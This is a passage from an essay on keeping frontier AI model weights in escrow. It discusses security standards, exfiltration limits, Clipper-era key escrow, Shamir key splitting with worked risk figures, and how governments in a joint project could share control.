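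*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for level 5, appeared in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard would keep model development on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in an enclave, a smaller group of machines in a single building that run only approved code. Two people would have to authorise each critical operation.

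Another proposed safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. It works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a test cluster produces 1,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, and the limit is twice that, or 8,000 bytes a second. A thief would need almost eight years to send out 2 terabytes of weights, or two years for a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. But 100 megabytes of training code would take only three and a half hours.

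Training code needs different protection from weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model. Unlike weights, those methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an insider can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A custodian that only needs to run the model shouldn't let its staff read the training code.

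None of these standards is ready to be cited in a contract. The task force behind the level 5 draft wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, lays the groundwork for guidelines on the computing equipment in AI data centres but leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to other work. For now, a project's contract would have to list the security measures it wants.

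Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for level 5 without government help. That favours government custody over an escrow firm, since governments already run security clearances. But governments lose secrets too. In 2015, the US personnel agency disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks.

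### An offline deposit and a running copy

A deposit that nobody needs to run is much easier to protect, because the custodian can keep it on encrypted disks in a vault with no network connection. The lab encrypts each new checkpoint with a public key, which can encrypt files but not decrypt them, and sends the checkpoint by courier on a single disk.

The custodian can check the hash of the encrypted file without opening it, but the lab could have encrypted the wrong checkpoint. Someone therefore has to open the deposit occasionally and run the tests described earlier. Four three-day tests a year would expose the deposit for 12 days.

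An attacker who had already planted software on the test cluster could copy 2 terabytes in 27 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, so running the deposit only for tests doesn't make it 30 times safer than running it all year. The custodian should therefore limit the connection and wipe the machines after each test.

A government that runs its copy continuously also exposes the weights to theft continuously. It could limit the damage from a theft by running only the weights and serving code and keeping the rest of the deposit offline. A thief who broke into the running service would then get a working model but not the means to develop the next one efficiently.

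### The dispute over encryption keys in the 1990s

Governments have argued about key escrow before. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorisation. The government would split each chip's unique key into two parts. NIST would hold one and a Treasury office the other, and both would be needed to use the key.

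In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way around Clipper's key escrow system. Each call carried a block of data that let the police identify the escrowed key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. Since there were only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could keep trying false blocks until the chip accepted one. Clipper would still encrypt the call, but the police could not use the escrowed key to decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

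The administration then promoted other forms of key escrow. Eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, replied in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They argued that a store of keys creates a way into encrypted messages that would not otherwise exist. Criminals and foreign spies would attack the store, and corrupt insiders could sell access. The risk would grow with the system's size, and the system might have to manage millions of keys and respond to police requests within hours.

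This argument's point about new targets applies directly to weights. Its point about scale is weaker here, because a project would store only a few dozen checkpoints from one lab and rarely open them. The lab would also have agreed to the deposit and been paid for it, whereas key escrow put other people's private conversations at risk.

There is also a stronger reason to keep a spare copy of a model than a spare key to a telephone call. Two callers have no use for their key afterwards, and if they lose it during the call they can start again. A project that loses its only copy of a model may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to replace it. The cryptographers recognised a similar difference, accepting that businesses might want to recover keys to their own stored data but seeing little demand for recovering keys to communications.

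Stolen weights do more lasting harm than a stolen encryption key. A user whose key leaks can protect future messages with a new one, but a lab can't change the weights a thief already has and can only wait for the model to become obsolete.

### Splitting the key among several holders

In Clipper's design, losing either part of a key made the other useless. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a more flexible method in 1979. It can, for example, split a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it, while two alone learn nothing about it. The holders might be the project, an escrow firm and three member governments.

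A real key is a very large number, but the method works the same way with a small one. Suppose the key that opens the deposit is 42. In the arithmetic below, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

1. A computer picks two random numbers, say 15 and 8, and forms the curve 42 + 15*x* + 8*x*².
2. It calculates the curve's value at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 65, 3, 58, 28 and 14, and sends one of these shares to each holder.
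3. It deletes the key, the curve and its own copies of the shares.
4. When a release condition occurs, three holders send their shares to a secure machine, which finds the only curve of this type that fits all three.
5. The curve's value at *x* = 0 is the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 65 − 3 × 3 + 58 = 244, which leaves a remainder of 42.

Two shares reveal nothing because every possible key, from 0 to 100, has exactly one curve that fits them.

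Suppose the holders are independent, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year and a 90% chance of agreeing to a proper release. The project can then compare different thresholds.

| Shares needed | Chance that attackers get enough in a year | Chance that a proper release succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99% |
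| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 59% |

If three of the five key holders are needed to release the deposit, the chance of compromise is the chance that at least three of them fail. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three fail is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², which is nearly all of the 0.008% total. The same calculation with 90% in place of 2% gives a 99% chance of a proper release. A single custodian with the same odds would have a 2% chance of compromise and a 90% chance of releasing the deposit, so splitting the key improves both.

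However, attackers can accumulate stolen shares over time. If the holders keep the same shares for ten years, each share has an 18% chance of being stolen, and the chance that attackers collect three rises to about 4.6%. The holders can prevent this accumulation by replacing their shares every year, without changing the key, and destroying the old ones. This reduces the ten-year risk to about 0.08%.

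The assumption of independence is doubtful because the five holders may buy the same security hardware, run the same software and face the same foreign intelligence agency. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that one shared flaw exposes all five, the total annual risk is about 0.5%, some 65 times higher than the figure in the table. The project should choose holders with different suppliers and staff, even if that makes the system harder to run.

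Governments may not decide independently either. If three of the holders are close allies that always vote together, and they have a 90% chance of approving a proper release, that release succeeds only 90% of the time. The same three could also open the deposit improperly without any other holder's agreement.

### Once the model is running

Splitting the key protects the model only while it is encrypted. To run the model, someone has to decrypt the weights, which puts the whole model in the memory of a group of chips. Whoever controls those chips may be able to copy it, and the other holders can't take back the key shares they contributed. There are three ways to reduce this risk.

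| Method | What it could prevent | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the model among sites | One site running or leaking the whole model | Slower answers, and one site can stop the service | Works for running models, but protects them weakly |
| Secure computation | Any single holder seeing the weights | Very long delays | Research on small models |
| Locked chips | Use of unapproved weights or code | New hardware and years of development | Partly available, but not secure against states |

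A project could put a third of the model's layers in each of three countries. Each site would run its layers and pass the results to the next. In *Petals* (2022), Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues ran a model with 176 billion weights this way on scattered consumer GPUs, at about one token per second. Dedicated sites with fast connections could be much faster. But if any site shut down, the model would stop.

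Spare copies of the parts would fix that problem but weaken the protection. The project could let any three of five sites run the model, but no two, by dividing it into ten parts and giving each part to a different set of three sites. Any two sites would then hold nine of the ten parts between them. That would give them a good start on rebuilding the missing part through further training, whereas two shares of a split key reveal nothing about the key.

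Secure computation protects the weights better. Each holder receives what looks like random numbers, and the holders calculate an answer together without any of them seeing the model. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues used three parties to run a model with 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours. Later systems are faster, but frontier models are far larger. The protection also fails if two of the three parties secretly combine what they hold.

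A locked chip would check a digital signature before loading a model and refuse any weights that the project hadn't approved. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the lock would also stop a custodian from removing the safeguards without the project's approval. If the lab encrypted the weights for those particular chips, a thief couldn't run a stolen file on others. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose "model locking" as one of several chip controls in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but they acknowledge that not all the controls requiring new hardware are ready to deploy. Even a perfect lock would control only which model runs, so a government could still ask an approved model to do something the lab had forbidden.

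Related designs would make a chip stop working unless an outside authority regularly renews its licence. One design that Ansari reviews would cut a GPU to 1% of its speed once the licence expired. Ansari thinks these designs still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers' current security designs don't cover physical attacks. This is a serious gap for custody, because a government that wants to break the rules will have the chips in its own building.

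Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler control. A cluster of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry text but not the traffic needed to join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, the 128 chips would hold about 10 terabytes, which is enough to run a trillion-weight model but less than the 14 terabytes needed for its full training state. The custodian could still train an adapter, and chips with more memory would weaken the limit.

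### Who would hold the weights in an international project

Proposals for joint AI projects are often more specific about who may develop a model than about who keeps it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution, backed by its member states, that alone could develop advanced AI. It would be highly secure and share the benefits among its members, so the consortium itself would presumably hold the weights. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would promote access to leading models. A member with access alone, like an ordinary customer, would have nothing if the project shut it out.

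Other proposals would have governments share control of the chips. Ansari describes two separate proposals by Belfield. One is for an American-led partnership of allies, and the other would require every party to approve a large training run cryptographically before it starts. Petrie and colleagues would require all or a majority of a set of governments to approve the licences that keep chips working. Ansari rates joint approval of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a government doesn't reply.

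The majority version suits a public project best, but it would fail in two hard cases. Suppose five governments share a project, and the cluster is in one of their countries. At least three governments must renew the chips' licence every 30 days, and the encrypted deposit can be opened only with three of the five governments' key shares.

First, if one of the other governments withdraws, the remaining four can still renew the licence and open the deposit. They need three agreements, and if each government agrees 90% of the time, they have a 95% chance of getting them. If the rules required unanimity, the departing government could shut down the project by refusing to sign. The departed government still has its old share, so the others should re-encrypt the deposit with a new key and destroy the old files. Otherwise, two later defectors could join it and open any old copy they had kept. The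 agreement should also specify whether a departing member keeps a right to use existing models, since the others will have little reason to grant one after it leaves.

Suppose instead that the host government seizes the cluster. The others refuse to renew the licence, but the chips may keep running for up to 30 days, and the host may have the equipment and experts to attack them. If it extracts the weights, it can run them on ordinary chips without a licence. If the contractor lab is also in the host country, the host may not need to break the chips, because it can try to take the lab's own copy under national law. Splitting the key to the deposit does not protect that copy.

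What the partners can do then depends on where they stored the deposit. If the only encrypted copy was at the seized site, their four shares are useless. If there were copies in two other countries, any three partners could open one, hire a successor and continue the project, although the host would still have the model.

The American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, on international control of atomic energy, proposed a similar solution. It would have spread an international authority's plants among different nations, so that a country that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive advantage. For an AI project, extra encrypted copies cost little and add little risk of theft as long as the key stays split. The main expense would be a second cluster outside the host country. Without it, the partners could decrypt the model but might wait months to run it on a useful scale.
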